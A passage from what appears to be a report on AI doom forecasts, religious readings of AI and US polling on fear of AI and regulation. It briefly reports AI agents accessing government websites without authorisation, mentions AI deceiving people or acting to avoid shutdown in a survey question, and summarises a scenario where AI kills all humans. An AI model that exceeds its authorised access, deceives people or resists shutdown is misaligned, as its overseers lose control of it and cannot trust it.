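| Forecast of catastrophe by the end of 2030 | Dana's confidence before | Confidence after an uneventful 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 99% | 50% | 1% |

One missed date should almost destroy the reputation of a forecaster who was nearly certain, but it should barely affect one who said 10%. If the forecaster who said 10% kept giving the same forecast for each new period, Dana's confidence would fall below 10% after 21 uneventful periods.

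Dana tracks each forecaster's record separately, but newspaper readers may not. If one researcher gives a 10% chance of disaster by 2030 and another gives 99%, a reader who remembers only that "AI experts" predicted disaster will blame both for the second researcher's mistake when it does not come. People who worry about AI therefore have a reason to object publicly when others on their side exaggerate.

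### Warnings without a date

The simplest way to avoid a missed date is to issue a warning without one. The best-known example is the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has published since 1947. Midnight stands for a global catastrophe, and the Bulletin's experts move the hands closer to it or further away when they think the danger has changed. The clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991, as the Cold War ended, and has stood at less than two minutes to midnight since 2020.

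The Doomsday Clock's setting of 90 seconds to midnight gives no date or probability, so an uneventful year cannot prove it wrong. The Bulletin also cannot earn trust by being proved right, because nobody can check whether 17 minutes was the right setting for 1991. The clock shows only whether experts consider the world more or less dangerous than before, and people may stop paying attention to that if the hands stay near midnight for decades.

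Most public estimates of p(doom) have no date either. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists figures of about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who also said that anyone giving such numbers is "just making a wild guess". The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the risk at 99.99%. He can repeat that forecast every year because it has no date, whereas a dated version could lose almost all its credibility if the date passed without a catastrophe.

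### Do nearer dates make people demand action?

Campaigners might accept the risk of naming a near date that proves wrong if it made the public take AI more seriously. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a near date has this effect in a March 2024 study of 2,440 American adults, described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). They randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become able to replace workers such as software engineers, teachers and nurses in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group received no date.

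Support barely changed for government responses such as retraining workers, a universal basic income, limits on automation and more money for AI research. People who read any of the dates expected automation slightly sooner, but even those who read "2026" did not want noticeably different policies.

The 2060 date was the only one that significantly increased worry about losing jobs. It raised worry about job losses within the next decade more than the 2026 date did, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. This is strange, because AI that arrives in 2060 should threaten jobs in 2034 less than AI that arrives in 2026. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found the distant forecast more believable. Readers who dismiss "2026" as hype may dismiss the whole article, while "2060" sounds like a careful expert's opinion.

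Menon and Zhang did not test this explanation, and chance could plausibly explain the result instead. Each group had about 610 people. If half of one group said they were worried, the share in another group would have to differ by nearly 6 percentage points to be statistically significant. When they combined the three dates, worry rose modestly, so all three may have had a similar small effect and only one happened to reach significance.

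The experiment was also about jobs rather than extinction, and most of the policies would help people cope with AI, not make it safer. Someone could be unmoved by a predicted date for mass unemployment and still want AI development halted if they thought AI might kill them. But the result is evidence against assuming that a closer date automatically increases support. If Menon and Zhang are right about credibility, people are less likely to believe a very near date in the first place, and they will also see it fail sooner.

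### The AI 2027 forecasts

The most prominent dated forecast about AI is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and rapidly becomes superintelligent. In one ending, AI kills all humans by mid-2030.

The title *AI 2027* gave many readers the impression that its authors were sure of the year. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that they were not. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, which can be much earlier than the median, the date by which they think the chance reaches 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 20% chance of reaching a milestone in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030, and smaller chances in later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the chances first add up to more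 than 50%.

The table shows how two of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, changed their median forecasts for when AI will at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. We calculated the April 2026 dates from their statement that their medians had moved earlier by about 18 months.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
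| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

Newspapers reported the first change as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted 2027 with new forecasts of the early 2030s for AI that can code by itself and 2034 for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project objected that such articles made the delay look longer by comparing its old most likely year with a different kind of figure from its new model. Kokotajlo's median had moved by less than three years.

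Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of the AI 2027 scenario, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the United States had built its AI policy around a fantasy. He described Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, as angry at having believed it. If that is accurate, the forecasters lost some trust inside the government when they revised their date, although Krishnan already had little reason to welcome their warnings. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus warned that exaggerated forecasts could leave the public in a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when AI that truly matches humans arrives.

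The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. Grading the scenario this way is close to what Rode and Fischbeck recommend, because it included many small predictions that people could check within a year. By April, Lifland and Kokotajlo had shortened their forecasts, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened them slightly again.

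The sharpest change in the forecasts came on 10 November 2026, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up from AI by November, so they had been wrong again, this time by underestimating progress.

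Sympathetic readers did not hold the changes against them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that "past predictive failures are not what is important." But he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at just under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He advised making plans that would work whether or not superintelligence arrived that year. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objected that METR's evidence concerned the automation of AI research and did not show that AI would soon surpass experts in other fields.

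These revisions differ from the climate predictions in Rode and Fischbeck's collection, in which the apocalypse stayed about 20 years away for half a century. Kokotajlo's median was about 50 years away in 2018, ten years away in late 2020 and five years away in January 2026, so it has come much closer despite the delay that made the news. We would expect a forecaster who responds to evidence to move the date in both directions, whereas a date that keeps receding suggests that the forecaster is ignoring the evidence. Large swings also mean, however, that no single version of the forecast deserves much confidence.

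Some AI predictions fit the pattern of receding dates. Marcus points out in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any individual human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026, Musk predicted that it would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027.

But a reader who reacted to such misses by discounting every AI forecast would have become less accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the public, professional forecasters and AI experts had all underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. These forecasts were about AI's capabilities, so their accuracy is weak evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

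In July 2026, the AI Futures Project also proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Someone who sees "2027" in one headline and "2040" in another could easily mistake this proposal for another postponed prediction.

The November forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development by a substantial amount, a condition that headlines tend to leave out. If companies or governments heed the warning and slow development, there may be no superhuman AI researcher at the start of 2028 as a result, but the public could still remember the warning as a false alarm.

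## Religious interpretations of AI and of AI safety

Christians who expect the end times may care more about how AI fits into biblical prophecy than about whether AI forecasters got a date wrong. Even if they agree that the end is near, they could disagree about an AI law. Those who see AI as the tool of a coming tyrant could support restrictions as a way to resist him, while those who expect the tyrant to impose the restrictions could see safety rules as the threat.

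### Peter Thiel's argument

Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir, is the best-known person to treat regulators as the threat. In autumn 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, who in Christian tradition rules the world shortly before Christ returns. Journalists obtained recordings. Thiel called the climate activist Greta Thunberg and critics of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist", according to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025). Gizmodo quotes him describing this century's Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Thunberg or Eliezer Yudkowsky.

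The name-calling rests on an argument, which Thiel had already explained in an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Since 1945, people have had good reason to fear that technology could destroy the world. Nuclear weapons came first, and AI is a later example.
2. People who are frightened enough will accept almost any authority that promises to keep them safe.
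3. Only a world government could stop dangerous technology everywhere.
4. To stop anyone from building dangerous AI, it would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".
5. Nobody could restrain this government or escape from it, so it would become a tyranny.
6. A worldwide tyranny that gains power by promising safety is the Antichrist.

Thiel uses the second step to fill what he calls a plot hole in two old novels, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson. In both, a charismatic Antichrist takes over the world, but it is unclear why people let him. Thiel answers that the Antichrist would talk about Armageddon "all the time". In the Bible, St Paul warns that destruction will come suddenly while people are saying "peace and safety", and Thiel treats that phrase as the Antichrist's slogan. He thinks promising peace and safety would win far more power now than in 1750, when the alternative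 was not the end of the world.

In First Things' *Voyages to the End of the World*, Thiel and Sam Wolfe trace the secular version of this choice to *One World or None?*, a 1946 propaganda film about atomic weapons. Since nobody would choose "none", the question makes world government look like the only option. Thiel and Wolfe rephrase it as "Antichrist or Armageddon?", which makes both options sound bad, and answer "Neither". They are vague about the alternative, beyond hoping for new miracles and technologies. In the interview, Thiel adds that stopping technology would be even more dangerous than developing it, because people in an economy without growth would fight over existing resources.

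Thiel rejects fatalism. He told the Hoover Institution that the future is not predestined and that there is always "a space for human agency". He believes God will work everything out in the end, but he doesn't think people should look at history from God's point of view. In *The Pope and the Antichrist*, a later essay in First Things, he and Wolfe suggest that Pope Benedict XVI may have kept quiet about the end times because he feared his predictions would fulfil themselves. They think an honest discussion would have given young people reasons for hope.

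Thiel's argument could turn people against AI rules without making them fatalistic. In the model *p* × *e* × *V*, it doesn't change a rule's benefit but adds to its drawbacks. Suppose a woman thinks a worldwide halt to AI development would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. If she also thinks the halt has a 15% chance of producing a permanent global tyranny, and that this would be as bad as the catastrophe, she should oppose the halt even though she still fears AI and thinks the halt would reduce the risk.

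The same woman might support a national audit law that cut the risk by only 2 points, if she thought the law had a 0.1% chance of leading to tyranny. Thiel's reasoning is a much stronger argument against a world authority than against audits in one country. But according to *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026), he has argued across his lectures that regulating AI in general helps the Antichrist.

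An atheist could accept the first five steps. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) calls the lectures "surprisingly libertarian", and warnings about overly powerful government are familiar from secular politics. The sixth step changes how people weigh the danger. People who think a treaty might lead to bad government can ask how likely that is and add safeguards, while those who think it would serve the Antichrist may refuse to bargain.

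### Objections to Thiel

Many critics point out that the theory suits Thiel's business interests. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that Thiel's Antichrist looks just like the people who want to regulate Thiel. This is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but a self-interested argument can still be sound. Smiley (2026) points out in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* that Thiel himself has the wealth, influence and technology to help a state watch its citizens. This point is more awkward for Thiel, because if mass surveillance is what makes a world government dangerous, his own company's products deserve some of the suspicion he directs at safety researchers.

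Lichtenberg also objects that the theory ends the debate, because nobody can discuss in good faith whether a rule is well designed if the people proposing it are serving the Antichrist, even unwittingly.

Religious critics dispute Thiel's theology and his politics. The apostle Paul writes that something is holding the Antichrist back, and Thiel suggests that this "restrainer" might be the United States, which he also considers a candidate for the Antichrist. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife replies that Paul never explains what the restrainer is. In Evangelicals Now's *The Antichrist?* (2026), the evangelical writer Leonardo De Chirico accuses Thiel of mixing ideas about the end of the world with politics that favor rule by the rich.

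Thiel says we should worry more about the Antichrist than about Armageddon because "no one's worried about it". In *Corrupting the Katechon*, Farrow says a similar claim in the second First Things essay is untrue. The *Left Behind* novels, in which the Antichrist becomes Secretary-General of the United Nations, have sold tens of millions of copies since 1995. Even if everyone had neglected the danger, that would be a reason to study it but not evidence that it is large.

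Safety advocates can best answer the third and fourth steps. Governments have limited nuclear tests by treaty without forming a world government. Training a frontier model currently takes enormous data centres, which inspectors could monitor without reading anyone's keystrokes. This reply will weaken if small groups learn to build dangerous AI on ordinary computers, because enforcement would then have to reach far more people. Yudkowsky, whose work Thiel once funded, also wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, not all science, as Thiel claims.

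### AI as an idol or the beast

Other Christians see the threat in AI itself. In the Book of Revelation, people worship a "beast" that rules the world. A second beast makes a statue of the first, brings it to life so that it can speak, and has people killed if they refuse to worship it. Nobody can buy or sell without a mark on the hand or forehead. Some Christians have identified this "mark of the beast" with barcodes or implanted microchips. AI is easy to interpret the same way because it can talk, like the statue, and could one day decide who is allowed to make a payment.

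*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 document on AI, refers to the talking statue in Revelation to warn about idolatry rather than to predict the end of the world. The Psalms mock idols for having mouths but being unable to speak. The document suggests that AI may be more seductive than past idols because it can speak, or at least seem to.

These readings differ in how much they imply people can change the future. People can stop worshipping an idol, so someone who thinks of AI as one can believe that society may still change course. But they may see this as a matter of personal restraint and have no strong view on audits. Revelation describes the reign of the beast as something that will happen, though each person can refuse the mark. Someone who thinks AI will bring about this reign might therefore be fatalistic about the world but not about their own soul, refusing to use AI while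 regarding a law against it as futile.

Belief in the mark of the beast could also turn people against regulation. If a safety law required everyone to prove their identity before using a powerful model, some people who fear AI as the beast's tool might fear the law for the same reason.

### What church leaders have asked for

In May 2025, evangelical and other Christian leaders sent President Trump a letter, published as the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). They wanted powerful tools for curing diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They suggested an advisory council to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do.

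The letter's signatories wrote that America must win the AI race and that they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly", so they were not calling for a slowdown. It is hard to see how a government could win that race and also avoid uncontrollable machines if its competitors were building them, and the signatories do not explain how.

The signatories believed in divine control of a kind, since they told Trump that he was the world's leader "by Divine Providence". Among Americans asked about the climate, those who believe in divine control tend to support government action less, but the signatories used the belief to argue for action. They told Trump that God had put him in office "for such a time as this", a phrase from the Book of Esther. In that story, Esther's cousin urges her to save the Jews from a massacre, even though he is sure that help will come from somewhere else if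 she keeps silent.

One signatory, Doug Clay, heads the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal denomination that officially teaches that the Rapture is imminent. His signature is a counterexample to the claim that people who expect Christ to return soon see no point in AI safety. But the letter does not mention the Second Coming, so it does not show that expecting it made anyone more concerned about AI.

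Southern Baptists writing about AI have mostly focused on human dignity. In 2023 they resolved that dignity must be central to any regulation of AI, according to The Washington Stand. In the Brentwood Statement, published by Lifeway (2026), Southern Baptist leaders warned that technologies have consequences nobody can foresee, and urged Christians to resist the pursuit of efficiency "at any cost".

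Catholic leaders have asked more directly for government action. In the USCCB's *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* (June 2025), several US bishops called on Congress to create a regulatory framework for AI. They quoted Pope Leo XIV's view that AI requires "responsibility and discernment".

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, to AI. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, on the rights of workers in the industrial age. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives its subject as "safeguarding the human person". The Washington Stand describes it as a defence of human dignity and expects it to put pressure on legislators on issues such as labour protections, children's safety and autonomous weapons. People can reduce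 most of the harms in these areas gradually, so someone can support the pope's aims without having an opinion on human extinction.

The encyclical's emphasis on human responsibility also implies that the future is open, since people cannot be responsible for what they could not have influenced. Thiel agrees with the pope that the future is open, but they disagree about who is endangering it. In lectures in Nashville in autumn 2026, Thiel accused Leo of using AI to distract from the Church's sexual abuse scandals, according to Tuddenham.

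Other religious leaders have focused specifically on the military use of AI. In April 2026, 20 of them wrote to Congress that a decision to kill "must never be delegated to a machine" (Axios, 2026). They objected that the Pentagon's policy on human judgement was vague and that the Secretary of Defense could change it at any time.

Statements like these show what leaders want, but their congregations may not follow, as happened after evangelical leaders backed climate legislation in 2006.

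### Is AI safety a doomsday religion?

Some critics think the people who warn about AI have founded their own religion. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared them to a millenarian cult in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). According to Tuddenham, Thiel told his Nashville audience that effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research, "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI".

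In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci argued that popular books by AI enthusiasts such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil repeat a pattern from ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The ancient writers felt trapped in a corrupt world and expected a perfect one to replace it, where the faithful would have glorious new bodies. In the AI version, people escape their ageing bodies by copying their minds into machines. Geraci thought these promises also helped researchers win money and prestige.

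Geraci wrote about people who looked forward to the transformation, so his thesis fits AI optimists better than it fits people who think superhuman AI would kill everyone, although some people expect either a utopia or extinction.

There are real resemblances between AI safety and millenarian groups. Many people in both expect a total transformation within their lifetimes and believe that most of the public has failed to notice. Some change careers or give away much of their money because of it. Both have revered writers, and both have had to explain why a date moved. The differences are just as real:

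| | Christian end-times belief | Warnings about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main grounds | Scripture | Arguments about AI and tests of models |
| Cause of the end | God | People and the machines they build |
| Who survives a catastrophe | The faithful are saved | Possibly nobody |
| Can people prevent it? | Usually not | Usually yes |

The last row matters most for policy because most people who warn about AI want a law or a treaty, whereas believers who expect the Rapture can prepare for it but can't prevent it through politics.

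Even if warnings about AI perfectly resembled religious prophecies, that would not show that the warnings are false. Isaac Newton spent years calculating when the prophecies in Daniel and Revelation would come true, and this has no bearing on whether he was right about gravity. Nuclear missiles are real even though they resemble the fire from heaven described in Revelation. If resemblance to a religion refuted a belief, it would also refute the optimists' hopes for AI, which were Geraci's original subject.

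The comparison with religion gives us a reason for caution. If people are naturally drawn to stories about the end of the world, many would believe in an AI apocalypse whether or not the danger was real. The number of believers would then be poor evidence that the danger is real, and we would have to judge the arguments and the tests directly. Critics should do the same, because calling a group a cult doesn't identify a mistake in its reasoning.

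Calling AI safety a "cult" might affect public support for it. If conservative Christians came to see AI safety as a rival religion, they might reject its warnings, as those in focus groups on climate change rejected any apocalypse that was not in the Bible. This is an inference from those focus groups, and other people might not care about the label. To test it, researchers could give two groups the same article about AI risk, add the word "cult" to one version, and compare the groups' support for a specific rule.

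### Surveys of religious people

Poll questions about religion and AI are often not about safety. According to The Baptist Paper, 28% of Protestant churchgoers disagree that they are concerned about AI's influence on Christianity and 11% are not sure, which leaves about 61% who are concerned. A concerned churchgoer may be thinking of sermons written by a chatbot and have no view on whether AI could kill anyone or whether AI companies should hire auditors.

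Neither of the two large surveys closest to this question links end-times belief to AI policy, because Billet's team pooled technology with other risks and Lundgren and Tallberg's model left out religion.

Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment would be easy to adapt because its imaginary proposals already included both national and international rules. Researchers could repeat it and also ask people whether they expect the Antichrist and whether they think he would use AI or suppress it. If Thiel's argument has caught on, people who think the Antichrist would suppress AI should be especially hostile to international rules. Those who think he would use AI should be more supportive of strict rules, at least if their own government enforces them.

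## Fear of AI catastrophe, support for rules and political action

Pollsters rarely ask about religion and AI safety together, but in 2026 they often asked Americans how much they feared AI and whether they wanted rules for it. If fear of a catastrophe usually made people give up, support for rules should be low in a country where many people fear AI.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. When offered four options for the pace of development, 30% chose stopping work on powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September,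 according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

At most 14% of adults did not support the standards. Even if all of them were among the 73% who were concerned about human survival, about four in five concerned people would still have been in favour.

Other polls from the same month had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that the public wanted to slow development but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

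### Do the most pessimistic people want fewer rules?

A more direct test is to compare people who are more and less pessimistic. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March 2026 said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The figure was 83% among people who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, 57% among those who expected equal amounts of good and harm, and 43% among those who expected a very positive impact.

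We would see the opposite if pessimists tended to give up on regulation. About 22% of the sample expected a very negative impact, and 17% of those did not say that the government had done too little. So only about 4% of the sample were both very pessimistic and not asking for more regulation, and some of them may have been content with existing rules or opposed to regulation on principle.

Political party alone cannot explain the pattern. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want more regulation (77% to 53%) and slightly more likely to be pessimistic. But if only party mattered, support for more regulation among the most pessimistic would have been at most 77%, even if they were all Democrats, and it was 83%.

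Democrats and Republicans are also much less divided over AI than climate. By the summer, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The equivalent figures for climate, in Pew's March survey, were 87% and 31%. Political identity, which is the main explanation for evangelical opposition to climate policy, therefore has less influence on opinion about AI, at least for now.

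However, respondents who expect AI to have a very negative impact on the country don't necessarily expect it to end the world. They could give that answer because they expect mass unemployment, which most people think governments can do something about.

### Worrying about the end and expecting it

The same objection applies to the 73% figure, because people can worry about a disaster they think is unlikely. A seemingly contradictory study shows how much the wording matters. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of 402 US residents by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world".

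Two other surveys fall between these results. In March 2025, 37% of adults told YouGov they were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) discusses a poll for The Argument, an American magazine, in which 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

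| Date | What people responded to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | "I worry that AI will take over the world" | Most disagreed |
| March 2025 | Concern that AI could cause the end of the human race | 37% concerned |
| May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% said likely |
| September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat") |

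Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone could disagree that AI "will" take over the world and deny that extinction is likely, but still tell the Quinnipiac University Poll that she is somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival. That answer expresses only mild concern about a possibility. The statement about taking over the world is also narrower, since AI might threaten human survival by helping a terrorist make a virus. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater worry, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents acting by themselves.

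Wording is probably not the only reason for the difference. Guingrich and Graziano surveyed paid online study participants in June 2023, when AI was far less capable. They also randomly assigned half of them to spend at least ten minutes with a chatbot immediately before the survey, and an ordinary conversation may have made AI seem harmless. To measure the effect of wording alone, a pollster would have to split one sample randomly in half and ask each half a different one of the two questions on the same day.

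Only the question about whether extinction is likely comes close to measuring apocalyptic belief. If the 2026 polls are comparable, nearly half of Americans worry about human survival without thinking that AI will probably end it. Their support for safety standards shows that worried people want protection, but not what people who expect extinction want.

### Before and after the September warnings

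The September polls followed several weeks of alarming news. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and that President Trump argued against one because China might gain an advantage. In the same month, OpenAI paused training after its agents accessed government websites without authorisation. The available comparisons don't show that this news frightened the public.

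Quinnipiac published no earlier figure for its question about human survival, but it did repeat a question about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points since April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%, a fall that could easily be due to chance. Pessimism had therefore risen well before the September warnings and then stayed level. But this question might not have captured the effect of the warnings, because somebody could become terrified of rogue AI and still expect a chatbot to be useful at work.

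Comparing different pollsters is even less reliable. In February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in September was 64%. These figures don't reliably show whether opinion changed, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost everyone in AP-NORC's poll answered too fast, too slow or about right. The share saying too fast appears almost unchanged if Pew's unsure respondents are included, but appears to fall from 75% to 64% if they are excluded.

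Interviewing the same people twice is the best way to measure change. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 1,241 of the people interviewed in February and March answered again in June and July. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 percentage points, though the margin of error just included zero. Opposition to building new data centres in respondents' own areas rose by 12.5 points over the same period, so the survey could detect a large shift in opinion.

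Those interviews ended on 19 July, so they can't show any effect of the September news. A third round would show whether people changed their minds afterwards, but not why. Everyone could hear the warnings, so there is no comparison group, and there were other events in the same months, including an election campaign in which data centres were a prominent issue.

British opinion may have moved more. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings about the technology, but the rise in worry is measured against earlier polls, so it could have started before that week.

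The polls show that the warnings did not cause support for rules to collapse, though a change of a few points in either direction could have gone undetected.

### Expecting AI to arrive anyway

Pollsters do not seem to have asked Americans whether an AI catastrophe can be prevented. The closest question is in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute published as part of its campaigning on AI. Respondents said whether they expected two kinds of AI to be developed or prevented. For "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled humans at a wide range of tasks, 75% expected it to be developed and 15% expected it to be prevented. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67% and 23%.

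Most of the same people wanted strict limits. The Future of Life Institute reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. About half expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly with minimal safeguards, but only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. So at least around 45% of adults expected a kind of development they did not want.

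These people are pessimistic, but not necessarily fatalistic. Some may think a treaty would stop superhuman AI if governments signed one, and others may expect scientists to make it safe first.

If a sense of inevitability made people stop caring about safety, those who were surest that AI was coming should have been the least cautious. Bryson Gillette divided respondents by how many questions they answered correctly about what AI can already do, and the results point the other way:

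| Score on AI's current abilities | Expect superhuman AI to be developed | Say it should never be developed, or only once proven safe |
|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 72% |
| Moderate | 66% | 64% |
| Low | 54% | 49% |

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, it is between groups, so we can't be sure that the individuals who expected superhuman AI were the ones who wanted it held back. Second, the questions on current abilities included whether AI can deceive humans and whether it can act to avoid being shut down. People who already thought AI was dangerous were more likely to answer these correctly, so a high score partly measures fear of AI.

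Some articles say the public believes AI is inevitable, although they did not ask people about this. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* says that Americans see the expansion of AI as "all but inevitable", but this is its own interpretation of polls on other questions. The headline of Live Science's *There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle* says that readers believe it is too late to stop AI, a claim based on reader comments. In Live Science's poll of 1,787 self-selected readers, 46% wanted to stop AI development now and another 30% wanted to delay it.

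### What support for a rule cannot tell us

A Live Science reader could sensibly vote to stop AI and then comment that it is too late, because someone can believe AI should be stopped and still expect that it won't be.

For the same reason, the 86% support for safety standards doesn't show that few Americans are fatalists. Suppose a quarter of adults are sure that AI will eventually kill everyone whatever governments do. They could still want independent standards because these might reduce fraud, protect children or make chatbots more reliable in the meantime. They might even welcome slower development more than other people do, since it could give them another ten years. If all of them supported the standards for such reasons, the poll could still have found 86% support.

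Agreeing with a pollster also requires no effort or sacrifice, so a fatalist has no reason to say that companies should be free to ignore safety. To identify fatalists, pollsters would have to measure response efficacy, the belief that an action would reduce the risk.

Questions about trust are a poor substitute for questions about fatalism, but they show that many people doubt the institutions that would make or follow the rules. About four in ten Americans trust neither party to handle AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders, and 67% disapprove of how Trump has handled it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who distrust the companies have a reason to want outside auditors, but distrust of politicians could lead them to see auditors as pointless, or could make them angry that nobody has acted. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in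 Utah, told the Associated Press that neither party was doing anything, but also that "we need to try to do something".

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, sounded more resigned. He mentioned the film *The Terminator*, in which machines try to wipe out humanity, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Taken literally, the statement is accurate, because one man can't control AI, but Theusch might still think that Congress could.

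### Why few voters put AI first

Few people seem to vote on AI, though we might expect them to if they truly believed it might kill them. In Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, only 6% listed AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not list it.

That leaves about 2% of voters who held both views, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. About 5% of the other voters ranked AI in their top two. The numbers are rounded, so the true gap could be slightly larger or smaller, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether people treated it as a political priority.

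This poll is the best polling evidence that apocalyptic belief about AI does not lead to political demands. One possible explanation is resignation: if nothing can prevent extinction, a voter might as well choose a candidate on other issues, such as the price of petrol. Jain prefers the explanation that the danger remains theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Dupuy made a similar point about people who know a catastrophe is coming but don't believe in it. Some voters may also expect extinction too far in the future to affect their vote this year. Voters would give the same answers in all three cases, so the poll can't distinguish between them.

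The way pollsters ask about priorities also has an enormous effect on the results:

| Poll | Choice offered | AI | Conflict with Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, May 2026 | The single top priority for Congress | 1% | 2% |
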